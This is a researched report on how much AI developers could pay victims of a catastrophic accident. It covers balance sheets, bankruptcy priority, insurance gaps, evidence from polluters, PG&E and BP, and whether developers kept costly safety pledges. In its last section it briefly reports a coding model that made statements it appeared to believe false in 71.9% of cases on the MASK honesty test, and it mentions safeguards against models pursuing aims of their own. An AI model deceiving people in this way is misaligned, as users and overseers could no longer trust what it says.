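
### What each developer has

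At the end of June, Anthropic still had most of the money it had raised from investors. Its prospectus, quoted by thezvi, showed $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments. The total was about $132 billion at the end of September, according to Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026). In November, the company sold about 956 million new shares at $83 each for $79.4 billion, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Prices Record $81.3 Billion IPO at $83 a Share, Topping SpaceX*. It raised another $26 billion by selling shares privately to technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Broadcom, which also supply its computing. Adding these sums to the September total gives $237 billion, before subtracting fees and any cash spent since September, so $230 billion is a reasonable round figure for December.

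Less is known about the other developers.

| Developer | Cash or other assets | Market value | What else affects victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $132 billion (September 2026), plus $105 billion from share sales (November 2026) | $1.75 trillion (November 2026) | Commitments of $900.9 billion up to 2045 |
| OpenAI | Raised $122 billion (March 2026) | $852 billion (March 2026) | About $300 million of insurance for AI risks (2025) |
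| Alphabet, owner of Google DeepMind | Hundreds of billions (July 2025) | Low trillions (July 2025) | Owns data centres that it could sell |
| Meta | Hundreds of billions (July 2025) | Low trillions (July 2025) | Yearly revenue in the hundreds of billions |
| SpaceX, owner of xAI | Raised $86 billion (June 2026) | $1.95 trillion (November 2026) | Expects up to $120.5 billion from Anthropic by 2029 |
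| Mistral | Not public | $6 billion (2025) | Yearly revenue of about $30 million |
| Imbue | Not public | $1 billion (2025) | Yearly revenue under $10 million |

The market values of Anthropic and SpaceX come from Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever, joining trillion-dollar club*. OpenAI has applied confidentially to list its shares, so investors cannot yet read its accounts. The source for its March fundraising is a minor website, Your AI Reference (2026). The figures for Alphabet, Meta and the two small developers are Trout's, from 2025. He describes the large groups' assets as net of debt, but the pages he cites are headed "total assets", so the groups may be able to pay less than he suggests. Alphabet has since announced plans to raise $80 billion for AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026).

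Limited liability also protects parent companies, so victims may be unable to collect from Alphabet or SpaceX if the company keeps its AI business in a separate subsidiary.

### What Anthropic owes its suppliers

Anthropic's commitments in the table come from an amendment to its prospectus filed on 10 November. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reported that Anthropic must pay $70.7 billion of the total in the year to September 2027. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reported that the company expects to have incurred $451.6 billion by the end of 2030.

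According to Infobae, Anthropic's largest creditors are Broadcom (about $161 billion in equipment leases), Google (at least $121.3 billion), SpaceX (up to $120.5 billion) and Amazon ($110 billion). Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft even for computing it does not use, and can cancel only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract. From March, it can leave the SpaceX agreement with 90 days' notice. About $213.8 billion of the total is less firm because it depends on termination rights or on conditions such as financing and permits, which leaves roughly $680 billion in firmer commitments.

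Anthropic's revenue has not quite covered its costs in 2026. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes third-quarter revenue of just under $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million. Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on $5 billion of computing rented at short notice and $2 billion of charges for a donation-matching programme. The adjusted margin of 11% that thezvi reported for the same quarter leaves out some of the costs behind this loss.

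Customers could also leave quickly. According to Observer, 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from usage-based sales, so customers can cut their bills by using Claude less. If revenue stopped and Anthropic kept paying for computing on schedule, its $230 billion would run out in a little over two years, even if it spent nothing on salaries. Lawsuits over a large disaster could easily last longer than that. Victims would therefore recover more if the company went bankrupt early, before paying the money to suppliers.

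Victims also couldn't sell all the chips that Anthropic uses, because it leases many of them. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that one company that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic has about $35 billion of debt, $29 billion of it guaranteed by Broadcom. A $63 billion deal announced in October has a similar structure. Broadcom has agreed that if Anthropic stops paying, it will make up any shortfall between the equipment's sale price and 72.5% of the outstanding amount. This could cost Broadcom about $43 billion, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*, which cites Fortune. The lenders can therefore recover money from both the chips and Broadcom's guarantee, neither of which is available to accident victims.

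### Why market value is not money for victims

Much of a developer's market value reflects profit it has yet to earn, and a court cannot make shareholders sell their shares to pay victims. The company could raise the money by selling new shares, but only at the price investors would offer after the disaster.

Share prices can fall fast even when nothing has gone wrong at the company. On its first day of trading, Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17. That fall cut the company's value by about $250 billion, more than all the cash it had. The $1.75 trillion valuation includes employees' share options and restricted shares. The shares already issued were worth about $1.3 trillion.

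Much of that value depends on staff who could leave. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to thezvi, or about $330 million of market value per employee. A bankruptcy court could sell the company's computers, patents and models, but it could not stop researchers from joining a rival. Trout says that assets such as algorithms and brands often lose most of their value when a company defaults. After a disaster, a court might also struggle to find a lawful buyer for the model that caused it.

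Trout thought that Anthropic might meet a large unexpected liability by raising more money, provided its investors were not "spooked". That could work if the company could nearly pay the debt already. But if it owed victims $500 billion and had $230 billion in cash, the first $270 billion from new investors would go to the victims, so nobody would invest unless the business was worth more than $270 billion, not counting that cash. Economists call this problem debt overhang.

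### How creditors would share the money

In bankruptcy, accident victims are normally unsecured creditors, meaning they have no collateral, and they rank equally with suppliers whose contracts the company has broken. Suppose a disaster leaves victims with $500 billion in claims and drives customers away, and Anthropic then abandons its computing contracts. The suppliers might claim $400 billion. They would claim less than the $680 billion of firmer commitments because they could rent some of the computing to other customers, and because some payments are not due until the 2040s.

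Suppose Anthropic has $230 billion and no secured debts, and owes $500 billion to victims and $400 billion to suppliers. Each creditor would get about 26 cents on the dollar, so victims would collect about $128 billion and suppliers about $102 billion. If the suppliers could claim the full $680 billion, victims would collect only about $97 billion.

Suppliers' claims could leave victims short even when the company has enough cash to pay the victims in full. Suppose the harm was only $150 billion, but customers still left and suppliers still claimed $400 billion. If the company's $230 billion in cash were split in proportion to the claims, the victims would collect $63 billion.

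Several other rules affect the victims' share:

- If the company keeps using a supplier's computing after it files for bankruptcy, it must normally pay for that use in full before paying victims. At the rate due in the year to September 2027, six months of computing would cost about $35 billion.
- American law limits a landlord's claim for future rent, generally to between one and three years' worth. This helps victims if the company has leased buildings, but the limit does not cover rented chips or cloud computing.
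- Shareholders who sue because the company misled them about its shares rank behind victims.
- In a liquidation, fines and punitive damages, which courts award to punish the company rather than to compensate victims, come after ordinary claims.

Victims would collect less if the company borrowed more and spent the money. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) reported that Amodei told CNBC Anthropic would like to use debt in future. If the company borrowed $100 billion without collateral and spent it on computing that had no resale value, the victims in the $500 billion example would collect $115 billion instead of $128 billion.

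Victims could recover much more if the business survived. It would keep paying its suppliers, so they would have no claims for broken contracts, and a court-approved plan could give the victims shares as well as cash. Suppose the business was still worth $300 billion, about a fifth of what investors thought it was worth in November, on top of its $230 billion in cash. The victims could then recover their full $500 billion.

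How much the company could pay therefore depends heavily on whether customers stay and governments let it keep operating. Both seem unlikely after a disaster that did $500 billion of damage, so $128 billion is probably the better estimate, although the amount could be higher if a few customers stayed.

### Trout's $20 billion test

In 2025, Trout asked whether each developer could pay an unexpected $20 billion in damages, the most commercial insurance coverage any company could get by combining several large policies. Several of his answers are now out of date because the developers' finances have changed so much since then.

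| Developer | Trout's answer in 2025 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet and Meta | Could pay | Could still pay |
| Anthropic | Probably not, unless it raised more money | Could pay with 9% of its $230 billion |
| OpenAI | Unclear, but short of ready cash | Could pay if it still has a sixth of the $122 billion it raised in March |
| xAI | Better placed than other start-ups | Part of SpaceX, which raised more than four times that amount in June |
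| Mistral and Imbue | Probably not | Probably still not, unless they have raised far more money |

Trout was more optimistic about xAI partly because Elon Musk, the world's richest person, backed it. But limited liability protects Musk's personal fortune, so victims could be paid from it only if he chose to rescue the company.

Passing the test means less than it did in 2025, because larger developers can also do more damage. A third of Anthropic's valuation was $20 billion when Trout wrote and about $580 billion at the close on 19 November. Insurers that specialise in AI told the Wall Street Journal that the largest developers may be accumulating liabilities of tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars (*AI runs into its next big obstacle*, Hindustan Times version). These insurers profit when developers worry about liability, and the article does not explain their estimate.

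The next table compares a wider range of harms with the resources of three companies: a small developer with $1 billion, Anthropic with $230 billion and a technology group with $400 billion. The sizes of the small developer and the technology group are illustrative, and for simplicity neither has other debts. Anthropic's suppliers would claim $400 billion if it failed.

| Harm | Small developer pays | Anthropic pays | Technology group pays |
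|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| $20 billion | $1 billion | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| $1 trillion | $1 billion | $164 billion | $400 billion |
| $5 trillion | $1 billion | $213 billion | $400 billion |

Large developers can pay for harms of around $1 billion from ordinary funds. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* reported that Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case and used some of its own money. A $1 billion accident would wipe out the small developer. In the $5 trillion cyberattack that Dean Ball imagined, even the technology group would leave 92% of the harm unpaid.

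Shareholders can also lose more than victims can collect. If a $1 trillion disaster destroyed Anthropic, victims would collect $164 billion, but shareholders would lose their entire $1.75 trillion investment. The $2 billion precaution in the earlier example reduced the chance of such a disaster from 1% to 0.5%. That reduction would save shareholders $8.75 billion on average, so they would gain by paying for the precaution.

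That incentive does not help the victims if the disaster happens anyway. It also weakens if shareholders expect to keep part of the business after bankruptcy.

### Insurance

Insurance can pay victims even after the developer has run out of money. But OpenAI had bought only about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks by 2025, according to a Financial Times report relayed by The Decoder. That is 1.5% of the amount in Trout's test. OpenAI was also considering insuring itself with some of its roughly $60 billion of investors' money. Self-insurance would not increase its total assets, but it could help victims if the company kept the money out of other creditors' reach.

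George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the Journal that larger developers are willing to pay for billions of dollars of cover, but "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, offers up to $50 million against errors by AI models. It would take 400 such policies to cover $20 billion. A policy of that size could still help compensate the victims of a start-up with few assets.

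Developers also have general liability and cyber policies, but these are least likely to pay after the disasters that safety commitments are meant to prevent. Trout thinks existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. If a hostile state used a model to shut down a power grid, an insurer might refuse to pay under both the war and infrastructure exclusions. Policies also limit the payout for each incident. In Trout's example, a technology company with a $5 million limit suffers a data breach that leads to 50 lawsuits, and its insurer pays $5 million in total.

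Insurers are now adding exclusions for AI itself. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in 2026 and may add others for AI agents. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports that by mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies across 49 states. That count overstates how much cover has disappeared, because insurers do not have to use every exclusion they file, and Bloomberg Law describes their use so far as limited.

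The exclusions matter because insurers mostly cover AI risks under policies that neither mention AI losses nor exclude them. The broker Aon estimates that such policies account for more than 90% of the AI risks that insurers cover. Many of them belong to businesses that use AI, and a victim who could not collect from the developer might sue one of those businesses instead. If its insurer has excluded AI, that business may be unable to pay either. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has told insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and that it will advise clients to buy from other insurers if theirs does so. Marsh acts for the companies buying insurance, so it has a commercial reason to object.

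Insurance policies written for AI also have gaps. Bloomberg Law explains that some cover only a named model used for a declared purpose. Others exclude "black-box" systems, whose behaviour the policyholder cannot explain. The black-box exclusion could rule out most frontier models, since Anthropic says developers "cannot fully control any given output or behavior".

Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its insurance may not cover all its liabilities, according to The National Law Review. CBS News also quotes its warning that even "the insurance industry in the aggregate" may lack the capacity to insure against a catastrophic AI incident. The industry's size suggests that this warning is realistic. Trout puts the spare capital of all American property and liability insurers at about $1.1 trillion. A single $1 trillion claim would use up nearly all of that capital, which also has to back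 the country's home, car and business policies.

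## What other hazardous industries show about asset limits

Shavell predicted that companies take too little care when they could not pay for the harm they might do. Economists have tested this mainly on factories and oil wells. The better studies look at moments when a court or legislature suddenly changed how much a company could lose. Comparing rich companies with poor ones would prove little, because they differ in many ways besides their assets.

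### Moving hazardous work into small companies

A large company can protect its assets by leaving dangerous work to a small one. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, asked whether American companies had done this with jobs that expose workers to slow-acting hazards. A disease may appear decades after the exposure, and by then the small company may have closed.

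Ringleb and Wiggins analysed the entry of small firms into the US economy between 1967 and 1980, a period in which liability rules changed. They link the new rules to substantial changes in how fast small corporations entered risky sectors. This pattern is consistent with companies evading liability, but the evidence is indirect. Ringleb and Wiggins counted companies rather than injuries, and small contractors may have multiplied in hazardous trades for other reasons, such as lower costs.

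*Accidents Waiting to Happen*, a later study, casts some doubt on the pattern. It compares accidental pollution releases across American states, some of which had made polluters strictly liable. It concludes that small firms may have specialised in riskier processes, but that their number had not necessarily grown. It also finds that strict liability made releases rarer and less severe, although this result appears only when the analysis allows for the possibility that pollution influences which states adopt the rule. So liability can reduce accidents overall even if some polluters are too poor to pay.

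Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026), in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, tracked sales of American oil and gas wells. Low-earning wells are sold especially often, and they tend to go to firms with lower revenue. The new owners produce about as much from them but are less likely to plug them (seal them so they cannot leak). The steady output suggests that the buyers are not simply better at running old wells.

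### Parent companies after *Bestfoods*

Before the Supreme Court decided *Bestfoods* in 1998, federal courts disagreed about when a parent company had to pay for pollution left by an insolvent subsidiary. In regions with about half of the country's reporting plants, courts could hold a parent liable if it controlled the subsidiary or, in some places, if it only had the power to control it. Elsewhere, they generally required an abuse of the corporate form. The Supreme Court rejected the broader tests, so parents gained protection mainly in the regions that had used them.

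Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, used this difference to estimate how protecting parent companies from liability affects pollution. Using the Environmental Protection Agency's plant records for 6,953 parent companies from 1994 to 2003, they compared plants that had the same parent or used the same chemicals across the two groups of regions. In the five years after the decision, plants whose parents had gained protection increased their toxic waste in the ground by 5–9% relative to the others.

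These plants made 15–17% fewer pollution-reducing changes to their production processes, such as modifying equipment, but no fewer changes to everyday practices such as record-keeping. Their production and employment did not measurably increase, so extra output does not explain the extra waste.

Other results also point to limited liability as the cause. Emissions did not rise at plants without a parent company, which had nothing to gain from the decision. Akey and Appel also found no clear change in air or water pollution, which the clean-up law largely did not cover. The increase came from subsidiaries that were slow to pay their bills, not from more solvent ones, which could expect to pay for their own clean-ups.

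Subsidiaries of listed companies increased their ground pollution by about 17%, so large owners did not behave better. The increase was concentrated in companies whose executives' pay rose with share-price volatility.

The study has several weaknesses. Companies report their own emissions, and nearly 85% of the records show no ground pollution, which makes percentage changes sensitive to how the analysis treats zeros. However, plants that already polluted the ground before the decision showed a similar increase. Akey and Appel also urge caution about the comparisons by solvency and executive pay, because the plants in those subgroups differed in other ways. They found signs that subsidiaries' credit had worsened but no statistically clear rise in closures.

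A 2008 court decision involving Apex Oil made some clean-up duties harder to shed in bankruptcy, which left less money for lenders. *Environmental Liabilities, Creditors, and Corporate Pollution* (2022) found that lenders then charged more to affected companies near bankruptcy, and that those companies polluted less. Lenders may therefore press companies for safety when the lenders would otherwise bear part of the cost of harm.

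Some companies respond to large liabilities by reducing risk rather than gambling. In *Growing Out of Trouble*, Gormley and Matsa (2010) studied companies whose workers had been exposed to chemicals newly found to cause cancer. Many of these companies bought large, unrelated businesses, which made bankruptcy less likely. Their managers may have been protecting their own jobs, but the purchases could also leave more assets to compensate victims.

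### Texas oil and gas producers

In 2001, Texas passed a law requiring every oil and gas producer to post a bond or an equivalent guarantee. A bond makes a third party pay, up to a limit, if the producer fails to plug its wells. The third party therefore has reason to charge risky producers more or refuse to cover them.

*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower 2019) uses state records on more than 10,000 producers to examine how the bond requirement changed the industry and its environmental record. Each producer had to comply when it renewed its annual licence between March 2002 and February 2003. The regulator had assigned the renewal months, so producers could not choose to comply late. Boomhower could therefore compare producers that already needed a bond with similar ones that did not yet need one.

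In the year the requirement took effect, an extra 5–7% of producers left the industry, on top of the usual 10% or so. The effect depended heavily on the producer's size, as these figures from Boomhower show. Boomhower treats companies with related owners as one firm.

| Size of firm | Approximate yearly revenue | Usual share leaving each year | Extra share leaving | Wells abandoned per 100 leases by departing firms, before | After |
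|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | Under $27,000 | 21% | 10% | 14.2 | 5.4 |
| Second fifth | $27,000–$86,000 | 16% | 11% | 8.6 | 2.7 |
| Third fifth | $86,000–$251,000 | 9% | 5% | 6.1 | 1.1 |
| Fourth fifth | $251,000–$1 million | 5% | 4% | 5.1 | 4.6 |
| Largest fifth | Over $1 million | 4% | 1% | 2.1 | 0.5 |

In the two largest groups, the changes could be due to chance. Across all departing firms, abandoned wells per lease fell by 65%.

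After the requirement took effect, violations of water-protection rules fell by about 24%. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), small drillers accounted for the improvement, and large drillers' record did not change. The requirement worked partly by making firms more careful and partly by driving out the worst ones, whose production moved to larger firms that broke fewer rules.

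The evidence on violations is weaker than the evidence on departures. Boomhower compared violations before and after June 2001, when the legislature passed the law, though no producer needed a bond under it until later. Firms may have improved early to get a cheaper bond, but something else could have changed at the same time. Blowouts, which are uncontrolled releases from wells, fell by 69% after the same date, and by 51% relative to neighbouring Louisiana, so a national trend is unlikely to explain all of the fall. However, many blowout records do not reliably identify the producer, so it is unclear whether small firms were responsible for the fall.

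Even with the bonds, Texas still has more than 11,000 abandoned wells to plug, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Six of them belonged to Heritage Standard, a small company that filed for bankruptcy in 2010 after the state ordered it to clean up contaminated groundwater near Midland. One reason may be that bonds are often too small. *Managing Environmental Liability* found that in 11 of 13 states, they fell short of the average cost of plugging an abandoned well.

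### PG&E's bankruptcy

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) supplies power to much of northern California. Investigators traced several wildfires to its equipment, including the 2018 Camp Fire, which killed 85 people. The company filed for bankruptcy in January 2019, citing billions of dollars in wildfire liabilities, according to United Policyholders' *Most PG&E Fire Victims Won’t Be Able to Appeal Claim Decisions*.

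PG&E agreed to pay more than $25 billion for wildfire losses. The American Bankruptcy Institute reports that governments and insurers received their settlements entirely in cash. Individual victims had to rely on a trust with a nominal value of $13.5 billion, which PG&E funded partly with its own shares, so their compensation depended on the company's share price.

The Fire Victim Trust made its first proportional payments in March 2021, at 30% of each approved claim (Insurance Journal, 2021). Its final payment, in October 2026, brought the total to 71.25%. By the end of that month, it had paid $13.96 billion of the $19.57 billion it had awarded (Fire Victim Trust, 2026). Victims of the Camp Fire had waited almost eight years and were still owed more than a quarter of their losses. PG&E's existing shareholders kept their shares, although the company diluted them by issuing new ones.

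People harmed by an AI developer would probably recover a smaller share of their losses than PG&E's victims did. PG&E's customers could not easily buy power elsewhere, so the business kept its value and its shares could help pay victims. An AI developer's customers could switch to a rival within days. In the earlier example of a $500 billion disaster at Anthropic, victims would recover 26 cents on the dollar.

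California regulators and the federal judge overseeing PG&E's criminal probation rebuked the company for breaking promises to reduce the danger from trees near its power lines, according to United Policyholders. Neither the threat of huge damages nor the judge's supervision was enough to make PG&E keep those promises.

### BP and the Deepwater Horizon

In April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers, and BP's well leaked oil into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days. Federal law capped BP's liability for damages at $75 million, not counting clean-up costs. BP said it would not rely on the cap, and in June it agreed to set aside $20 billion for claims. In 2015, it settled with the federal government and five states for about $20.8 billion. By 2018, BP put the total cost of the disaster at about $65 billion, more than 800 times the cap.

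BP paid so much for reasons beyond goodwill. The liability cap did not cover clean-up costs or government penalties, and it would not apply if BP had been grossly negligent, as a federal judge later found it had been. BP also needed the government's permission to keep drilling in the Gulf. It could afford to pay because it had made about $17 billion in profit in 2009 and owned oilfields it could sell.

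A legal cap therefore matters less when a company is rich and wants to stay in business. But BP had far more to lose than any small Texas driller, and that did not make it careful enough to prevent the disaster. Its managers took risks that a court judged grossly negligent, even after a 2005 explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 workers and the company's next chief executive promised to concentrate on safety.

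### Which findings apply to AI developers

The Texas study is the best guide to how small AI developers would respond if a state required them to guarantee payment for harm. Some would probably leave the industry and others would take more care. The size of the effect is harder to predict because insurers have records on thousands of wells and know roughly what plugging one costs, but have no similar records for AI disasters.

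The evidence on moving hazards into small companies applies only partly to AI developers. Training a frontier model costs billions of dollars in computing, so a developer cannot easily leave that work to a company with few assets. It could more easily leave risky uses of a finished model to small customers.

Among large developers, the *Bestfoods* study is most relevant to Alphabet and SpaceX, which could keep their AI businesses in subsidiaries. It suggests that a rich parent will not always spend enough on a subsidiary's safety if it can avoid paying for the subsidiary's harm. The study is less relevant to Anthropic, which has no parent. The estimated 5–9% increase is a poor guide to the size of the effect in AI. The court decision removed only part of companies' liability, and the plants still had to follow federal rules on handling waste. AI developers face fewer such rules.

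Big AI developers may need extra pressure even if the large Texas drillers did not. In Shavell's model, a firm's assets matter relative to the harm it could do. The largest fifth of drillers included any firm with more than about $1 million in yearly revenue. Boomhower roughly estimates that an abandoned well does $120,000 of damage, which is more than four times the yearly revenue of any firm in the smallest group. A $1 trillion disaster would cost about 15 times Anthropic's yearly revenue at its third-quarter rate, so by this measure Anthropic looks more like the smallest drillers than the largest. The comparison is imperfect because every driller knows its wells will eventually need plugging, while a developer's managers may think a catastrophe will never happen.

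BP's case applies to large developers facing harms they could survive. A rich developer would have strong reasons to pay a $20 billion claim if it wanted to keep its customers and the government's goodwill. None of the studies or cases shows how a company behaves when the harm is very rare, has no precedent and would cost far more than the company owns. The three main studies could detect changes in conduct because they covered thousands of companies and many years of routine activity. Even the nuclear industry, which has its own liability law, has had too few serious accidents for a similar study. PG&E and BP together paid or agreed to pay about $90 billion, less than a tenth of the cost of a $1 trillion disaster.

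## Whether developers have kept promises that became costly

AI developers keep many of their safety promises, but most of those promises require little sacrifice. Publishing a test report takes some researchers a few weeks, while holding back a finished model can cost billions of dollars in revenue. A better test of credibility is whether developers kept promises that required giving up computing power, sales or their competitive position. Only a few such cases are public, and in most of them the company itself judged whether it had complied.

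### Anthropic's pledge to pause

When Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, it said it would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind. The AI Monitor's *The Voluntary Brake* calls this a clear promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm until the necessary safeguards were ready.

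Anthropic loosened the terms of its pledge before dropping it. In October 2024, it replaced its fixed tests with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from being dangerous. A footnote in the same version of the policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor reached a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. In March 2025, it dropped a promise to have tests for the next safety level ready by the time it built models at the current one.

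Anthropic's safety policy became expensive to follow in May 2025. The company could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would help amateurs make biological weapons, so it released the model with the stronger safeguards the policy required. These included classifiers, which are AI systems that screen requests and answers. Anthropic had measured an early version of the classifiers and found that it added about 24% to the computing needed to run a model.

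Anthropic kept that promise, but eight days before the release it narrowed the security standard it was about to meet. The standard had already excluded theft by the most sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and anyone a state had compromised. Anthropic explained that the main danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that few employees could steal one.

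On 24 February 2026, Anthropic released version 3.0 of the policy, which replaced the pledge to pause with public goals, regular reports on its models' risks and promises that depend on what competitors do. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

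Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave another reason. He said the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities" (quoted in Gallagher, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*). He does not believe Anthropic made unreasonable judgments as a result. But a developer that must stop when it finds a danger has a reason not to find it, so a stricter penalty can make its promise less reliable if it runs the tests itself.

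In July 2024, the critics Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that companies would discard pledges like this one once they became inconvenient, because investors and computing suppliers would not tolerate limits on their returns. *The Voluntary Brake* accepts that one company pausing alone might leave the world less safe, but concludes that a company should not have the final say on whether it pauses. It also acknowledges that outside regulators may not yet be competent to make that decision.

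Both sides therefore blame competition. But Anthropic dropped the pledge before competition had forced it to choose between pausing and breaking its word. It did so because it expected the pledge to become too hard to keep, writing that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for.

Version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, still contains two promises to delay. Both concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that could replace all its researchers and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or that help to double the pace of AI progress. The first is the promise to match competitors' precautions if every competitor has contained the risk. Under the second, if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or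 until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

Neither promise covers a close race against a careless competitor, which is when Anthropic would lose the most by delaying. The company says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations too. If it relies heavily on competitors' risks to justify going ahead, its board and the trust that elects some of the directors must approve the decision, but they are not obliged to refuse. According to TechTrenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, Anthropic similarly said in a June report that it would pause only if its competitors verifiably did the same.

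Anthropic also decides when a model counts as highly capable. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Its researchers attributed much of the acceleration to help from AI, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. These findings do not establish that Anthropic has crossed its own threshold, which is based on overall capability and measured against the fastest sustained pace of progress before AI contributed much.

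### OpenAI's pledge of computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over the next four years.

OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, less than a year after creating it, when the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips and never given it anything close to the promised 20% of computing power. Only OpenAI has the figures needed to confirm or refute that report.

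Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied to Leike that the company had a lot more to do. In August 2024, after senators asked about the pledge, he wrote that OpenAI would give at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts "across the entire company". OpenAI could therefore count work on everyday problems, such as blocking harmful requests, towards a pledge it had made for research on superhuman AI.

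The original pledge would also have taken up a shrinking share of OpenAI's computing power, because it applied only to what the company had secured by mid-2023. If the company's total doubled every year, 20% of the 2023 amount would be 1.25% of the total four years later. But the team needed its share at once, when chips were scarce and product teams wanted them too. For comparison, Anthropic said in September 2026 that about 6% of its AI research computing had gone to safety in a sample week, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*.

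### Promises that depend on competitors

OpenAI added an exception for competition to its safety policy ten months before Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. Google DeepMind and Meta had already published policies that made their promises depend partly on what other developers did.

| Developer | Date of policy | How competitors affect the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | February 2025 | Its use of its own safety measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones |
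| Meta | February 2025 | A danger counts only if Meta's model would "uniquely enable" it |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | It may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Anthropic | July 2026 | It promises to delay only if it has a clear lead or all relevant competitors have contained the risk |

OpenAI says that before using the exception in its Preparedness Framework, it would confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

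Meta promised to stop developing a model if it posed a critical risk that the company could not reduce. But if a competitor had already released a model with the same dangerous ability, Meta's model would no longer "uniquely enable" the harm, so the promise might not apply, even without an announcement from Meta.

Developers state these exceptions openly and have a reasonable basis for them, since withholding a dangerous model achieves less if everyone can already use a similar one. But the exceptions also make the whole industry's promises depend on its least careful member. One reckless release could allow several other developers to relax their safeguards without breaking their own policies.

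### Disputes over what a promise covered

In August 2025, xAI promised not to deploy any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of whether AI systems make statements they appear to believe are false. A week later, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time on the test. xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding.

That defence is partly persuasive, since people are less likely to ask a coding tool for advice about the world. But Gallagher replies that the danger of losing control is greater with models that carry out tasks on their own. As she describes it, the limit also had no exception for coding models. Complying would have meant retraining or withholding a new product within days of publishing the rule. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just inside the limit.

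OpenAI faced a similar dispute in February 2026 over GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it classified as highly capable in cybersecurity. Gallagher says this classification should have triggered safeguards against the model pursuing aims of its own. OpenAI admitted that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard. But it called the wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were meant only for models that could also work alone for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that the wording was clear.

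In the same month, Google released an update to Deep Think, a version of its Gemini 3 model that spends longer on hard problems. The update scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had promised new safety evaluations whenever an update brought "a material increase in performance". A spokesperson first said that the evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro applied because Deep Think ran on that model, and later added that Google had done further tests. A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is plausible but unproven.

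Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks breaches of AI safety policies, so she is not neutral. Even so, none of the three companies needed to amend its policy to release its model, because each relied on its own reading of the policy or the facts. Making policies harder to amend would not have prevented these disputes unless an outsider could also decide what the policy required.

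### Scores on the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined a larger group, the sixteen companies that had signed up to eight commitments the White House announced in 2023, including testing models before release and reporting their limitations. The researchers drew up a detailed scoring guide and applied it to each company's public disclosures.

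OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model. The average score on that commitment was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

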